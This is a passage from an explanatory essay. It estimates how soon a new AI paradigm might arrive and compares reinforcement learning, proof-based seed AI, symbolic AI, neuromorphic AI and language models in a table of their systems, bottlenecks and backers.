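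Progress may be faster than in the past. Alexander argues that although the easiest ideas are found first, fields attract more researchers over time, and AI has grown exceptionally quickly. AI systems now help with research too, and METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. If new ideas also came twice as fast, the next three years would count as six, and the formula would give 6/15, or 40%. But finding a new paradigm is not a well-specified task, so the speedup could be much smaller.

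An advance as important as the transformer might also not be the one needed. The transformer made it practical to train on enormous amounts of text, but it did not solve continual learning. If two ideas are missing, which Hassabis says is possible, the wait will be longer than for one. If advances arrive at a steady but unknown rate, and the possible rates are weighted to reproduce Alexander's formula, the chance of two within three years is (3/12)², or about 6%.

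If we accept Hassabis's 50% chance that current methods already suffice, and assume that otherwise one idea is missing, Alexander's rule gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25, or about a 62% chance that developers will have every idea they need within three years. If two ideas are missing instead of one, the chance falls to 53%. Most of the total comes from Hassabis's estimate, so a better estimate of waiting times would change it only a little.

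Developers would then have to make the idea work. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, but Alexander thinks most of that time went into scaling up, and laboratories now have the computers. Faster development is plausible for a method that runs on ordinary GPUs and learns from existing data. It is less plausible for agents that learn from their own experience, because somebody must first build their environments or wait for results from the real world.

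Alexander also expects the largest laboratories to avoid new paradigms while language models keep improving, and to try the available alternatives quickly if the models stop improving. But Ineffable Intelligence and LeCun's AMI Labs already have their own funding, so a new paradigm could emerge before then.

Alexander expects that paradigm to keep neural networks and probably deep learning, because the brain is a neural network and has general intelligence. The brain's example shows that neural networks can be enough, but not that other designs would fail. A better reason is that a method that still uses neural networks can reuse existing chips, software and perhaps trained models, which gives reinforcement learning and brain-inspired algorithms an advantage over purely symbolic or proof-based systems.

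### The designs compared

Reinforcement learning has the best prospects of the four, because it is already part of the leading systems and would remain useful if pretraining reached a limit. Neuromorphic AI is harder to judge, because it has achieved the least as a general system but a single discovery could quickly change that. Proof-based seed AI and symbolic AI seem more likely to contribute components, such as proof checkers, than to reach superintelligence by themselves. The table compares all four with language models and lists the result that would most improve each design's chances.

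| Design | Most general working system | Main bottleneck | Current backers | Result that would most raise its odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | DeepMind's XLand agents, which can play unfamiliar games in one simulated world | Rare rewards and too few realistic environments | Ineffable Intelligence; Oak Lab | An agent with no pretraining makes a scientific discovery outside a simulator |
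| Proof-based seed AI | No complete system; Steunebrink's partial implementation came closest | Stating formally what counts as an improvement; the Löbian obstacle | A few independent researchers, such as Abram Demski | A program proves that a major rewrite is useful and approves a successor as capable as itself |
| Symbolic AI | Cyc | Learning new concepts without people to enter them | Gary Marcus and Unreasonable Labs, both in combination with neural networks | A symbolic system learns its own concepts in many fields and outperforms language models there |
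| Neuromorphic AI | SpikingBrain2.0, a converted transformer | Nobody knows how the cortex learns | Intel, Zhejiang University and TU Dresden, mainly for chips | A learning rule taken from the brain masters language from about as many words as a child hears |
| Language models with reinforcement learning | Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra | Judging open-ended work and learning on the job | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | A model carries out a long, open-ended research programme to expert standard without human guidance |
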